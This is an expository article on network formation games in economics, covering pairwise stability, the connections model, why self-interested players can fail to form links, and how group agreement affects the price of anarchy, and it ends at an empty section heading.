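# Why networks fail to form among self-interested players, and what can make them form

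## Players, links and what makes a network stable

A network formation game is a mathematical model of how people, firms or countries become connected when each chooses its own connections. It belongs to game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists use such games to study friendships (through which many people hear of jobs), research partnerships between firms, trade agreements and alliances. *A Survey of Models of Network Formation* (Jackson, 2003) distinguishes these cases from networks that a single owner designs, such as an airline's routes.

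Researchers who study network formation want to know which networks self-interested players will form and how good those networks are for the players as a group. In many of the games they study, the players may end up with no connections at all, even though some network would make every one of them better off. Economists have proposed remedies ranging from side payments to repeated dealing. Evaluating these remedies requires a few terms, many of which come from *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* (Jackson and Wolinsky, 1996).

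### Players, links and consent

A player is anyone who chooses which links to propose, accept or cut. A link is a relationship between two players, and a network is a list of the linked pairs. Three players A, B and C have three possible links, A–B, B–C and A–C. Each link is either present or absent, so the three players can form eight networks. Five players have ten possible links and 1,024 possible networks. In the standard model, links don't vary in strength, so a close friendship and a slight acquaintance count the same.

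Two players must both agree to form a link, but either can cut it alone. Suppose two firms are deciding whether to share their research, and sharing would add 3 to firm A's profit and take 1 from firm B's, because B would give away more than it learned. Together the firms would gain 2, but B refuses and the link does not form. Heydari, Kanik and Montoya-Blandón (2025), in *The R&D Productivity Puzzle*, found this kind of reluctance in simulations of competing firms, where a firm that was less productive at research always gained from a link to a more productive one, but the more productive firm sometimes lost.

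Some links need no consent, such as citing an article or linking to a website. Bala and Goyal (2000), in *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation*, study games of this kind, in which one player can create a link alone and only that player bears its cost. Marriage, friendship, trade and alliances need both sides to agree, and Jackson (2001), in *The Stability and Efficiency of Economic and Social Networks*, treats mutual consent as the more common case. From here on, every link needs the consent of both players.

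### Payoffs, efficiency and externalities

A payoff is a number that measures how well off a player is. In a network formation game, a player's payoff depends on the whole network, not just on the player's own links. By convention, every player's payoff is zero in the empty network, which has no links.

Research sharing again provides an example, this time with three firms that sell the same product. In *R&D Networks*, Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez (2000) introduced a model in which a firm's research lowers its own production cost and its partners' costs, while all the firms still compete for customers. In a simplified version, each firm does a fixed amount of research, which lowers its own unit cost and that of each partner by 1. The price equals a maximum minus the three firms' total output, and that maximum is 7 above the unit cost before any research. Each firm then chooses its most profitable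 output given what the other two produce.

With no links, every firm produces 2 units and earns 4 before the cost of research, which is the same in every network. If A and B share research, their unit costs each fall by 2, while C's falls by 1. A and B then produce 2.5 units each and earn 6.25 each. C faces two rivals with lower costs, so it produces 1.5 units and earns 2.25. Subtracting the 4 that each firm earns in the empty network gives the payoffs in the second row below, and the same calculation gives the others.

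| Links | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A–B | 2.25 | 2.25 | −1.75 | 2.75 |
| A–B and B–C | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A–B, B–C and A–C | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 6.75 |

Firm A has one link in both the second and third rows, but its payoff falls from 2.25 to 0 when B also starts sharing with C. This is an externality, the effect of a link on the payoff of a player who is not part of it.

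An efficient network is one with the largest possible sum of payoffs. Here it is the complete network, in which every pair has a link. Economists also use a weaker standard, Pareto efficiency. A network is Pareto efficient if no other network would make some player better off without making another worse off. The network with links A–B and B–C is Pareto efficient, since any change would reduce B's payoff of 5, but its payoffs don't have the largest possible sum. Comparing sums makes most sense where players can pay one another, because those who gain from a move to the efficient network could then compensate those who lose.

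Externalities can be harmful or beneficial. Jackson, Rogers and Zenou (2016), in *Networks*, give the example of a person who loses touch with an old friend whose news might have been valuable to the person's current friends. People who decide about their own links tend to ignore such effects on others. As a rule of thumb, players therefore form too few links when externalities are beneficial and too many when they are harmful.

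Jackson and Wolinsky's model of co-authors shows the harmful case. Researchers divide their time equally among their joint projects, and a project is worth less to both authors when either has other projects. A researcher with n projects receives 1/n + 1/m + 1/(nm) from a project with a co-author who has m. Four researchers who work in two separate pairs get 3 each. If one member of each pair starts a project with a member of the other pair, those two rise to 3.25 and their original partners fall to 2. Jackson reports that the four researchers stop adding projects only when everyone works with everyone. By the formula, each then gets 7/3, less than the 3 they started with.

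The rule of thumb has exceptions. Each new link among the three firms harms the firm left out, yet the complete network has the highest total profit. That result depends on the amount of research being fixed. When Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez let competing firms choose how much research to do, each firm did less as collaboration spread, and an intermediate level of collaboration was best for society.

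### Nash equilibrium and pairwise stability

The most widely used prediction in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own. Applying it to networks requires defining what the players choose. In the simplest version, which Jackson credits to Roger Myerson, all players simultaneously name the partners they want, and a link forms between any two who name each other.

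Suppose two firms would each gain 2 from sharing research. If each names the other as a partner, the link forms and neither wants to withdraw, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But it is also an equilibrium if neither names the other, because a firm that changes its choice alone still has no partner. Jackson and colleagues call Nash equilibrium "a clumsy tool" for network formation because it considers only changes that one player makes alone, while forming a link requires both players to act.

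Jackson and Wolinsky therefore proposed a test that applies to the network itself. A network is pairwise stable if it meets two conditions:

- no player gains by cutting one link;
- no two unlinked players would add theirs with one gaining and the other not losing.

The empty network of the two firms fails the second condition, since both would gain from the link.

If the three firms in the table start with no links, A and B both gain by linking. B then gains by linking with C (5 instead of 2.25), and C agrees because its payoff rises from −1.75 to 0. A and C now get 0 each, so both gain by linking with each other. In the resulting complete network, there are no links left to add, and a firm that cut one would drop from 2.25 to 0. The complete network is therefore the only pairwise stable one. Heydari and colleagues proved that it stops being pairwise stable once the gap in the firms' research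 productivity is large enough.

Some games have no pairwise stable network. Jackson describes an example, from joint work with Alison Watts, in which four players trade goods with everyone they can reach through the network. When player 1 is linked to player 2, and player 3 to player 4, each player gets a payoff of 7. Players 2 and 3 then gain by linking, which gives them 8 each and players 1 and 4 13 each. Player 3 can now get 11 by dropping player 4, and does so. That leaves player 2 with 6, so player 2 drops player 3 and returns to 7. Players 3 and 4 now have no links and a payoff of 0, so they link again for 7 each, which restores the original network.

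Pairwise stability is also a weak test because it covers only changes to one link at a time. A network can pass even if one player would gain by cutting two links at once, or if a group of three would gain by rearranging its links together. Jackson therefore suggests treating pairwise stability as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a network to last.

### The connections model

Jackson and Wolinsky's symmetric connections model can illustrate most of the arguments about missing links. In this model of communication, people learn things from their friends and, with some loss, from friends of friends, but only direct friendships take effort to maintain.

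Two numbers describe the model. The first, δ (delta), lies between 0 and 1 and is the value of a direct contact. Each further step multiplies the value by δ again, so a friend of a friend is worth δ², and a contact at three steps δ³. The second number, c, is the cost that a player pays for each of their own links. Player i's payoff is

uᵢ = Σⱼ δ^d(i,j) − c · kᵢ

where d(i,j) is the number of links on the shortest path from i to j, the sum covers every other player whom i can reach, and kᵢ is the number of links that i has. Both ends pay, so each link costs 2c in total.

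In a line of three players, 1–2–3, player 1 reaches player 2 directly and player 3 in two steps, and pays for one link. The payoffs are:

- player 1: δ + δ² − c
- player 2: 2δ − 2c
- player 3: δ + δ² − c

With δ = 0.5 and c = 0.4, the two end players get 0.35 each and the middle player, player 2, gets 0.2. Player 2 connects the other two and pays for two links, but gets the least. The link between players 2 and 3 also gives player 1 a benefit of δ² = 0.25, at no cost to player 1. Externalities in this model are never harmful, because a new link can only shorten the paths between other players.

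A third link, between players 1 and 3, would give each of them a direct contact worth δ in place of an indirect one worth δ², at a cost of c each. They gain only if c is below δ − δ², which is 0.25 here. At a cost of 0.4, the link lowers the sum of payoffs from 0.9 to 0.6.

The same comparison decides which networks are efficient for any number of players n. Jackson and Wolinsky proved that there are three cases:

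| Cost of a link | Efficient network |
|---|---|
| c below δ − δ² | Complete network |
| c between δ − δ² and δ + (n − 2)δ²/2 | Star that includes everyone |
| c above δ + (n − 2)δ²/2 | Empty network |

A star is a network in which one player, the centre, is linked to each of the others, the leaves, and there are no other links. The line of three players is the smallest interesting star. With five players, δ = 0.5 and c = 0.6, the star is efficient because c lies between the limits of 0.25 and 0.875.

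When link costs are low, any two players without a link gain by adding one and nobody loses, so the complete network is best. In the middle range of costs, a direct link costs more than it adds if it only replaces a contact at two steps. The best network then connects everyone with as few links as possible and keeps the indirect contacts short. Connecting n players takes at least n − 1 links. The star uses exactly n − 1, and Jackson points out in *Network Formation* that it leaves no two players more than two steps apart. Other networks that connect everyone with n − 1 links have longer paths. For example, four players in a line also use three links, but the two ends are three steps apart and their contact is worth only δ³ to each.

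The proof starts with a connected group of m players with k links. The links contribute k(2δ − 2c) to the sum of payoffs. The m(m − 1)/2 − k pairs without a link contribute at most 2δ² each, since they are at least two steps apart. A star has m − 1 links and reaches that maximum for every unlinked pair. Compared with the star, each extra link changes the total by at most 2δ − 2c − 2δ², which is negative whenever c is above δ − δ².

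One large star is also better than several small ones. A new leaf adds one link, worth 2δ − 2c to its two ends, and also a two-step contact with every leaf already there. The more leaves a star has, the more the next one adds. This is why the upper limit on c rises with n: a link whose cost exceeds its direct value δ can still be worth having for the group, provided that it opens up enough indirect contacts. The total for a star of n players is

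(n − 1)(2δ − 2c) + (n − 1)(n − 2)δ²

and setting it to zero gives the limit δ + (n − 2)δ²/2. Above that cost even the star is worth less than no network.

Jackson and Wolinsky note that these results carry over to other rules under which closer contacts are worth more, including one under which contacts beyond two steps are worth nothing. But the results depend on every player staying in the network. Lombardi, Ciardiello and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Network Design under Node Failures*, let each player drop out with some probability after the links have been paid for. If the centre of a star drops out, the leaves lose all contact with one another. With four or more players, there is then a range of link costs for which every efficient network has more links than the star but fewer than the complete network.

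Efficiency depends only on the sum of the players' payoffs, and a star divides that sum unevenly because the centre pays for n − 1 links while each leaf pays for one. A star can therefore be efficient but unstable if its centre prefers to cut links.

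## Why no links form when everyone could gain

An unwilling centre is one of four reasons why players can end up with no links at all:

- Nobody proposes a link, because nobody expects anyone else to propose one.
- The first link does not pay on its own, although several links together would.
- The player who bears the cost of a link is not the one who gains from it.
- A partner may cheat once the link exists, for instance by taking a firm's research results and giving nothing useful in return. A player who expects this refuses the link, and the usual remedy is repeated dealing.

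The remedy depends on the cause. Two firms that have merely failed to approach each other can solve their problem by talking, but talking will not persuade the player at the centre of a star network to keep links that leave it worse off.

### Nobody proposes because nobody else does

In the partner-naming game Myerson introduced in 1991, proposing a link is free, but a link needs both players to name each other. The variable sᵢⱼ is 1 if player i names player j and 0 if not, so a link between i and j needs sᵢⱼ = sⱼᵢ = 1.

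Suppose that nobody names anybody. If one player i named some of the others instead, sⱼᵢ would still be 0 for each player j whom i named, so no link would form. The network would stay empty and i's payoff would stay at zero. This holds for every player, so nobody can gain by changing only their own choice, and "no proposals" is a Nash equilibrium.

The proof does not depend on the size of the payoffs, so it holds even if every link would greatly benefit both players. *Building social networks under consent* (Gilles, 2019) calls the result Myerson's Lemma and concludes that "rational self-interest easily results in complete failure".

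The same game usually has other equilibria besides the empty network. A network arises in some Nash equilibrium exactly when no player would gain by cutting any set of their own links. This is because, if the others name only their current partners, a player can drop links alone but cannot add any. The empty network meets this condition because it has no links to cut, and many other networks meet it too. Among the three firms that share research, each new link benefits both firms it joins, so no firm ever wants to cut one. All eight possible networks are therefore Nash equilibria, from the empty one to the complete one, in which every firm gets 2.25. Myerson's result gives no reason to expect that self-interested players will fail to link, although it shows that they can.

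Jackson finds the empty outcome "especially unnatural" when links bring positive payoffs. If two firms would each gain 2 from a link, a firm that names nobody gets 0 for certain, while a firm that names the other gets 2 if the other names it back and 0 otherwise. Naming the other firm is never worse and sometimes better, so economists call naming nobody a weakly dominated strategy. If neither firm uses a weakly dominated strategy, they name each other and the link forms. The same reasoning rules out every network except the complete one for the three research firms.

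This reasoning extends to any number of players if a player without links always gains from getting one, whatever links the others have. Naming somebody then weakly dominates naming nobody, so every player names somebody. If no proposal is returned, as when A names B, B names C and C names A, then B would gain by naming A, so this is not an equilibrium. The connections model meets the condition whenever the cost of a link, c, is below the value of a direct contact, δ, because a player's first link then yields a net gain of at least δ − c.

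The proviso is important. Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç (2008), in *Pairwise-stability and Nash equilibria in network formation*, give an example in which two players would gain from a link and the empty network still survives:

| Links | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1–2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1–3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2–3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1–2 and 1–3 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
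| 2–3 and one link to player 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| All three | 2 | −3 | −3 |

Player 1 gains from every link, so player 1 names both of the others. Players 2 and 3 would do well by linking only with each other. But suppose player 2 names player 3, and player 3 names everybody. Player 3 is then linked to both of the others, and player 2 gets −2. Player 2 would have got 0 by naming nobody, so naming nobody is not weakly dominated.

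The empty network also passes a stricter test, trembling-hand perfection, which requires each player's choice to remain best when the others occasionally make mistakes. Suppose player 3 means to name nobody but names only player 2 with a small probability ε, and names both other players with the same probability. Player 2 could gain 1 in the first case and lose 2 in the second, for an average of about −ε, so player 2 still prefers to name nobody.

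That calculation treats the two mistakes as equally likely. For player 3, however, naming only player 2 is harmless, because player 2 does not respond, while naming both lowers player 3's payoff by 1, because player 1 does respond. Myerson proposed another test, proper equilibrium, which assumes that players make mistakes far less often when those mistakes hurt them more. Player 2 can then expect that if player 3 proposes a link, player 3 has most likely not linked to player 1, so player 2 names player 3 in return. Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç proved that this test removes every equilibrium that leaves out a link from which both ends would gain, provided that no player is ever indifferent to a change in their own links. But the test is demanding, because players must reason very finely about mistakes that nobody has yet made.

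### When a proposal costs something

Approaching a possible partner takes time and effort that the proposer cannot recover after a refusal. *The Role of Beliefs and Confidence in Building Social Networks* (Gilles and Sarangi, 2005) therefore studies a version of Myerson's game in which each proposal lowers the proposer's payoff, whether or not the other player returns it.

Suppose each proposal in the two-firm example costs 0.5. If both firms propose, each gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If only one does, it gets −0.5 and the other gets 0. When neither proposes, a firm that switches to proposing alone now falls to −0.5 instead of staying at 0. The empty network now comes from a strict equilibrium, one in which any player who changes only their own choice does worse. The same is true with any number of players, because a player who proposes to k others who do not propose back bears k proposal costs and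 forms no links.

Ruling out weakly dominated strategies no longer helps, because proposing to nobody is now the only best response when nobody else proposes. If a firm believes that the other will propose with probability p, its average gain from proposing is 2p − 0.5, so it proposes only if p is above one quarter. Any positive probability would be enough if proposals were free, while p would have to be above three quarters if each proposal cost 1.5.

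Gilles describes this equilibrium as "strong" rather than strict. In game theory, no group of players of any size can gain from a strong equilibrium by changing their choices together. The empty network is not strong here, because the two firms can both move from 0 to 1.5 by proposing to each other. Gilles's own example of a trade network, discussed below, also contradicts the label. The distinction matters because group agreement could not be a remedy if the equilibrium were strong.

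Whether a link forms also depends on who pays for it. *Nash equilibria of network formation games under consent* (Gilles, Chakrabarti and Sarangi, 2012) compares games in which both ends pay with games in which only one does. In an example from Gilles, a link is worth 2 to player 1 and 10 to player 2, and the cost of proposing it is 5 for player 1 and 7 for player 2. If both must pay, player 1 would lose 3 and so refuses. If only the player who starts the link pays, player 2 can propose it and gain 3, while player 1 can accept for free and gain 2. Refusing is then weakly dominated for player 1, so player 2 has good reason to expect acceptance.

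### The first link does not pay on its own

In the examples so far, at least one pair of players would have gained by linking. Sometimes no pair would gain from a single link, but a larger group would gain from several. Gilles gives an example, based on earlier work by Jackson and Alison Watts, in which three players trade two goods, X and Y.

Each player receives one unit of either X or Y, with equal probability. A player who consumes x units of X and y units of Y gets utility √(xy), so either good is worthless without the other. Players who are connected, directly or through other players, trade at market prices. Each link costs c = 0.52, and the members of a connected group split the total cost of its links equally.

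If only two players link, half of the time they hold the same good and have nothing to trade. Otherwise they swap half a unit, and each gets √(½ × ½) = 0.5, so the expected gain is 0.25 each. But each pays 0.26 for half of the link, which leaves an expected net loss of 0.01.

If two links connect all three players, the chance that everyone holds the same good falls to one quarter. Otherwise, two players hold one good and the third holds the other. The player with the scarce good then gets about 0.71 and the other two about 0.35 each, for an average of 0.471. Before the players know which goods they will receive, each can expect three quarters of that average, or 0.354. The two links cost 1.04 in total, or 0.347 per player, which leaves each player with an expected gain of about 0.007.

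In this example, the empty network is pairwise stable. Discussion between two players would not change that, because they would correctly decide against a link. The network with two links is also pairwise stable, because cutting a link would reduce a player's payoff to 0 or −0.01. All three players would have to act together to move from the empty network to the one with two links. None would have to make a sacrifice for the others, because all connected players share the costs equally and have the same expected payoff.

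Three players face this problem only in a narrow range of costs. If c is below 0.5, the first link is worth its cost, and if c is above about 0.53, even two links together are not. At somewhat higher costs, though, a larger group may succeed. By Gilles's formula for a market of any size, at c = 0.535 two connected players lose 0.018 each and three lose 0.003 each, but four gain 0.003 each. At that cost, no group smaller than four would want to start forming links.

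### The player who bears the cost is not the one who gains

In the connections model, the costs and benefits of a link can fall on different people. The table shows this for the five-player example, with δ = 0.5 and c = 0.6, by listing the payoffs in stars of different sizes. Any players outside the star get 0.

| Players in the star | Each leaf | Centre | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
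| 3 | 0.15 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.65 | −0.4 | 2.2 |

With two players, there is a single link and both lose. As the star grows, the leaves do better because each new leaf gives them another contact two steps away. A leaf in the full star gets 0.5 from the centre and 3 × 0.25 from the other leaves, minus the link's cost of 0.6. The centre has only direct contacts and loses 0.1 on each, so its losses grow with every leaf.

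The centre of the full star therefore gains 0.1 by cutting a link. The leaf it drops loses 0.65, and the other three lose 0.25 each because they can no longer reach that leaf, so the leaves lose 1.4 in total. Forming all the links at once would solve the three traders' problem but not this one, because the centre would start cutting links as soon as the star existed. The leaves gain more than enough from the star to pay the centre to keep its links, but the model so far has no payments.

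Jackson and Wolinsky proved that if δ is below c, every player who has any links in a pairwise stable network has at least two. Suppose a player has only one link. The partner gains only δ from it, because it leads to no one else, and δ is less than the link's cost c, so the partner cuts it. This rules out every star. At these costs, a star is the only efficient network with any links, so no pairwise stable network with links is efficient.

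A circle, in which each player is linked to two neighbours, does satisfy this condition. With five players, everyone has two direct contacts and two contacts two steps away, and gets 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is more than in the empty network. But a player who cuts one link turns the circle into a line, with that player at one end. The player now has only one link and reaches the others at one, two, three and four steps, which raises the player's payoff to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 − 0.6 = 0.3375.

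Once one player has cut a link, others have reason to follow. In a line, the player next to an end pays 0.6 for a contact that is worth only 0.5, and gains by dropping it. The line gets shorter until nothing is left:

| Network | Who cuts | Payoff before | Payoff after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of five | Any player | 0.3 | 0.3375 |
| Line of five | Player next to an end | 0.175 | 0.275 |
| Line of four | Player next to an end | 0.05 | 0.15 |
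| Line of three | Middle player | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Single link | Either player | −0.1 | 0 |

Could some more complicated network survive? If every linked player has at least two links, the network must contain a closed loop, because someone who follows the links can always leave a player by a different link and must at some point come back to a player already visited. A player on a loop can cut one of its links, save 0.6 and still reach everyone the other way round. The contacts that become more distant are worth less than this saving:

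- In a loop of three, the former partner moves from one step away to two, a loss of 0.25. The two players outside the loop move at most from two steps to three, a loss of 0.125 each. The total is at most 0.5.
- In a loop of four, the former partner moves from one step to three, a loss of 0.375. The fifth player moves at most from two steps to four, a loss of 0.1875. The total is at most 0.5625.
- In a loop of five, the former partner moves from one step to four and another player from two to three, for a total loss of 0.5625. (Any extra link inside this loop would create a loop of three, where cutting pays as well.)

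In every network with links, some player gains by cutting one. In the empty network, no two players want to add a link, because each would get −0.1. The empty network is therefore the only pairwise stable one, even though the star is worth 2.2 in total and the circle would make every player better off.

Lower costs change this. Jackson and Wolinsky showed that the complete network is the only pairwise stable one when c is below δ − δ², and that the star is pairwise stable when c is between δ − δ² and δ, though often not alone. With five players and δ = 0.5, the cases are as follows:

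| Cost of a link | Efficient network | Pairwise stable networks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Complete | Complete |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Star | Star and circle, among others |
| 0.5 to 0.5625 | Star | Empty and circle |
| 0.5625 to 0.875 | Star | Empty |
| Above 0.875 | Empty | Empty |

The third row shows two obstacles together. At a link cost of 0.55, the circle is pairwise stable and gives each player 0.4, but the two players who formed the first link would each lose 0.05. Even if the circle formed, its total value would be 2, less than the 2.6 of a star, which the player at the centre would not maintain. Jackson and Wolinsky call such networks over-connected because they use more links than the efficient star. Their larger example has 16 players in the shape of a tetrahedron, with δ = 0.9 and c = 1. It is pairwise stable with 18 links and, by their formula, worth about 140, while a star would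 need only 15 links and be worth about 167. When links cost more than a direct contact is worth, players may form no links or too many, depending on the numbers.

*Strategic Random Networks* (Golub and Livne, 2010) models a related failure in large groups of people who meet for the first time, such as new business students. People choose how much to socialise. More socialising makes friendships more likely but takes time, and people value both their friends and their friends' friends. The network stays sparse and fragmented until the value of a friend of a friend passes a threshold. The group as a whole would do best to start socialising intensively at half that threshold.

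The reason is again that people ignore what their links do for others. Someone who makes twice as many friends gets roughly twice as many friends of friends, but if everyone does so, each person gets roughly four times as many. Nobody takes account of this when deciding alone. Between the two thresholds, the ratio of possible to actual welfare grows without limit as the group gets larger. Unlike the players in the five-player example, these people form some links, but they still lose nearly all of the possible benefit.

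### Adding links one at a time

Pairwise stability concerns whether a network would last once it exists. Watts (2001), in *A Dynamic Model of Network Formation*, studied how players might form a network in the connections model. In Jackson's description, the process starts with the empty network, and one pair of players is chosen at random in each period. The two players can then add or cut their link under the same rules as in the test for pairwise stability, comparing only their payoffs immediately before and after the change.

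When δ is below c, this process never starts. The first two players to meet would each get δ − c, which is negative, so they do not link. Every later pair faces the same empty network and makes the same decision, however much a larger network would be worth. With 100 players, δ = 0.5 and c = 0.6, a star would produce a total of about 2,406, but no two players would form the first link. Even when a pairwise stable network exists, such as the circle at c = 0.55, the players have no way of getting to it.

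When c is below δ, the first pair does link, but the efficient network may still not form. Suppose c is 0.4, so that a star is best. If player 1 meets player 2 and then player 3 meets player 4, they form two separate pairs instead of starting a star. Song and van der Schaar (2015), in *Dynamic Network Formation with Foresighted Agents*, note that in models of this kind, whether the efficient network forms depends on which pairs happen to meet early, and that it becomes less likely as the number of players grows. They also object to the assumption that players look only at immediate payoffs, since people may accept a costly link now if they expect it to lead others to form links later.

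Even players who do not look ahead may escape the empty network by accident. Jackson describes a version of the process in which players occasionally do the opposite of what they intend. Among the three traders, a single mistake may be enough. If A and B link by accident, each has −0.01 and would cut the link if their pair came up again. But if either of the other two pairs comes up first, those players gain by linking, and all three traders end up with 0.007. The chance of this is two in three if every pair is equally likely. In the five-player example, accidental links would not last, because in any network they produced, some player would gain by cutting a link. The players would eventually return to the empty network.

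## Agreement in pairs and groups, trust, and outside recommendations

The simplest remedies change how players coordinate without changing any payoffs. Players might agree on a network before they make their proposals, trust one another to accept good proposals, or follow advice from someone outside the game. Any player can still cut a link alone, so these remedies work best when the better network would last once it formed. The five-player example is a hard case for them because in every network with links, some player has a reason to cut one.

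### Agreement between two players

Economists call a Nash equilibrium pairwise if no two players can change their proposals together and help one of them without hurting the other. In the empty network, two players have no links to cut, so together they can only link with each other. Joint moves by pairs therefore rule out the empty network only if some single link would help one of the two players it connects without hurting the other.

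Two firms that would each gain 2 from sharing research meet this condition. Even if each proposal costs 1.5, they can agree to propose and end up with 0.5 each. They need no contract, because a firm that expects the other to propose does best by proposing too. The three traders and the five players fail the condition, because a single link would leave both of the players it connects worse off.

The Nash condition also rules out some networks that are pairwise stable. In one of Gilles's examples, three players get 3 each in the complete network. Player 3 would get 0 by cutting one link but 5 by cutting both, so the network is pairwise stable but not a Nash equilibrium.

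Some economists have tried to reach the same networks without assuming that pairs act together. *Equilibrium refinements for the network formation game* (2019) defines trial perfect equilibrium, a stricter version of Nash equilibrium for players who choose alone. This equilibrium supports the same networks as pairwise Nash equilibrium if no player is ever indifferent to a change in their own links.

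Harrison and Munoz (2008), in *Stability and equilibrium selection in a link formation game*, instead make players slightly unsure about the payoffs. Only one equilibrium survives this uncertainty, and it can conflict with the prediction from joint moves. In games with two players and two choices, a little private uncertainty generally leads each player to the choice that is best against a partner who is equally likely to make either choice. In the example of the two firms, if a proposal costs 0.5, proposing to such a partner yields 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on average, so the link forms. If it costs 1.5, proposing yields −0.5 on average, so neither firm proposes, even though each would gain 0.5 if they agreed to link.

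### Agreement within a larger group

The three traders need an agreement among all three. Jackson and Van den Nouweland (2005), in *Strongly Stable Networks*, therefore let groups of any size act together. Group members may add links among themselves and cut any link that one of them has. A network is strongly stable if no group can use such changes to make one member better off without making another member worse off.

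The empty trade network fails this test because all three traders would gain by forming two links together. The network they form passes it, since a third link would add a cost without adding a trading partner, and no smaller group would gain by leaving. At higher link costs, the agreement may have to include four or more traders. For such cases, Gilles describes tests called stability of order r, which allow joint moves by groups of up to r players.

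Jackson and Van den Nouweland proved that strongly stable networks, when they exist, are the efficient ones. They focused on the case where the members of each connected group share its total value equally. In that case, strongly stable networks exist if the payoffs satisfy top convexity, which means that no smaller group could produce more per head than all the players together, so none would gain by leaving.

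The star in the five-player example meets this condition. It produces 2.2 / 5 = 0.44 per player, while four players could produce at most 0.225 per player. If the five players shared the total payoff equally, the star would be strongly stable. But in the connections model each player keeps their own payoff, and the centre of the star gets −0.4.

With those payoffs, the empty network is not strongly stable, because a group of four or five players can still gain by forming links together. Two players cannot gain this way, and neither can three, because the middle player in a line loses and so does everyone in a triangle. Four players can form a circle and get 2 × 0.5 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.05 each, and a circle of all five would give each player more.

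The circle is not strongly stable either. A group may consist of one player, and any player in the circle gains by cutting a link, after which the network unravels. The same test rules out every other network with links, so no strongly stable network exists in this example.

It may seem odd to reject the empty network because of an agreement that the players would immediately break. A weaker test, coalition-proofness, counts a group's plan only if no member or smaller group would then depart from it, so it gives a more sensible account of what players can achieve by talking. The empty network passes this test in the five-player example, because under any plan with links, someone would want to cut one. It still fails among the three traders, who can agree to form their network and would keep to that agreement.

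*The Price of Anarchy in Cooperative Network Creation Games* (2009) points out that a Nash equilibrium can be bad because players are selfish or because they fail to coordinate. If no group of players can gain by moving together, selfishness is the only possible cause. Twenty players can form more than a million groups. The paper also notes that checking whether any group can gain is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for all large networks.

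### How much waste group agreement removes

Even when players form a network, it may be much worse than the best possible one. Computer scientists measure this loss with the price of anarchy, which is the total cost of the worst stable network divided by the total cost of the best possible network. A value of 1 means that every stable network has the lowest possible total cost.

They usually calculate it for a game in which players minimize their costs. A link forms only if both players agree to it, and each of them pays α for it. Each player also pays 1 for every step to every other player. Being cut off from anyone costs so much that the players always form a connected network, so these results do not apply to the empty network, but they do show how much better stable networks become when larger groups can act together.

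With five players and α = 5, a line and a star each have four links, which cost 40 in total. The distances add up to 40 in the line and 32 in the star, so the line costs 80 and the star, which is the best network, costs 72. The line is pairwise stable because a link between its two end players would cost each of them 5 and reduce each one's total distance by only 4. It is also the worst stable network, so the price of anarchy is 80/72, or about 1.11. Larger groups would not agree to change the line either. Moving to a star would raise the centre's cost to 24, from at most 17 in the line, and every other change would also hurt someone whose consent it needs.

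With many players, group agreement can make a much larger difference. In *The Impact of Cooperation in Bilateral Network Creation*, Friedrich, Lenzner and colleagues (2022) compared several degrees of cooperation. Their most detailed results are for networks without loops. The table gives these results for n players and link costs α from 1 to n.

| What players can do | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|
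| One player cuts a link, or two players add one | Grows like √α |
| Also, a player swaps one partner for another who gains | Grows like log α |
| A player changes any number of links, if every new partner gains | Constant if α is at most √n, grows like log α if α is well above √n |
| Any three players rearrange their links together | Constant |

These are rates of growth, not exact values, but they differ widely. At α = 10,000, √α is 100 and log₂ α is about 13. When one player can build a link without the other's consent, the price of anarchy is constant for most link costs. Requiring consent makes the worst stable networks much worse, but in networks without loops, agreement among three players is enough to make the price of anarchy constant again.

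Friedrich and colleagues proved that, for networks of any shape, agreement in groups of every size keeps the price of anarchy constant unless α is close to n. When α is close to n, the price of anarchy grows no faster than log n / log log log n.

These results assume that all links are equally long. Gawendowicz, Lenzner and Weyand (2025), in *Cooperation in Bilateral Generalized Network Creation*, give each possible link its own length. A link of length w costs each of the two players it connects αw, and each player wants a short total distance to all the others. In this model, group agreement helps only if the lengths are metric, meaning that a direct link is never longer than a detour through other players, as with distances on a map.

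A simplified version of one of their examples shows how groups help. A hundred people live in the same town, 0.03 from one another, and each has a separate link of length 1 to a hub. With α = 100, a link between two neighbours would cost each of them 3 but shorten the distance between them by only 1.97, so no pair adds one.

Suppose one resident drops the link to the hub and links to ten neighbours instead. The resident saves 100 on the old link, pays 30 for the new ones and, after all changes in distance, gains about 87. Each neighbour pays 3 but gets a short route to ten people at once, and gains about 16. The pairs had found no benefit because each considered only one link at a time.

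For metric lengths and α no greater than n, the price of anarchy grows in proportion to α if only pairs can cooperate, and in proportion to √α if every group can. Gawendowicz and colleagues conclude that players need to propose links jointly, since consenting to one player's proposals may not be enough. Their bounds leave some doubt about this, because when one player makes all the proposals, the price of anarchy is only known to lie between a multiple of √α and α + 1. When α is above n², even agreement among all players does not improve the rate of growth.

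For arbitrary lengths, the price of anarchy is at least α + 1 however large the cooperating groups are, and at most 2(α + 1) even if only pairs can cooperate. In one example of the lower bound, α is 9 and ten players are at distance 0 from one another. An outsider has a link of length 10 to one of them, although a link to any of the other nine would have length 1. This network costs 380 in total, but would cost 38 with a short link in place of the long one.

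Any of the nine players could offer the outsider a short link. The link would cost that player 9 and bring the outsider 9 closer, so the player would only break even. The rest of the ten would also come 9 closer to the outsider, at no cost. No player therefore has a reason to offer the link, and discussion does not give them one. The outsider would save 171 and could easily compensate one of the nine, but the game does not allow payments.

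Gawendowicz and colleagues leave open whether their game always has a stable network. A low price of anarchy is of little use when no network is stable, as in the five-player example.

### Trust in place of agreement

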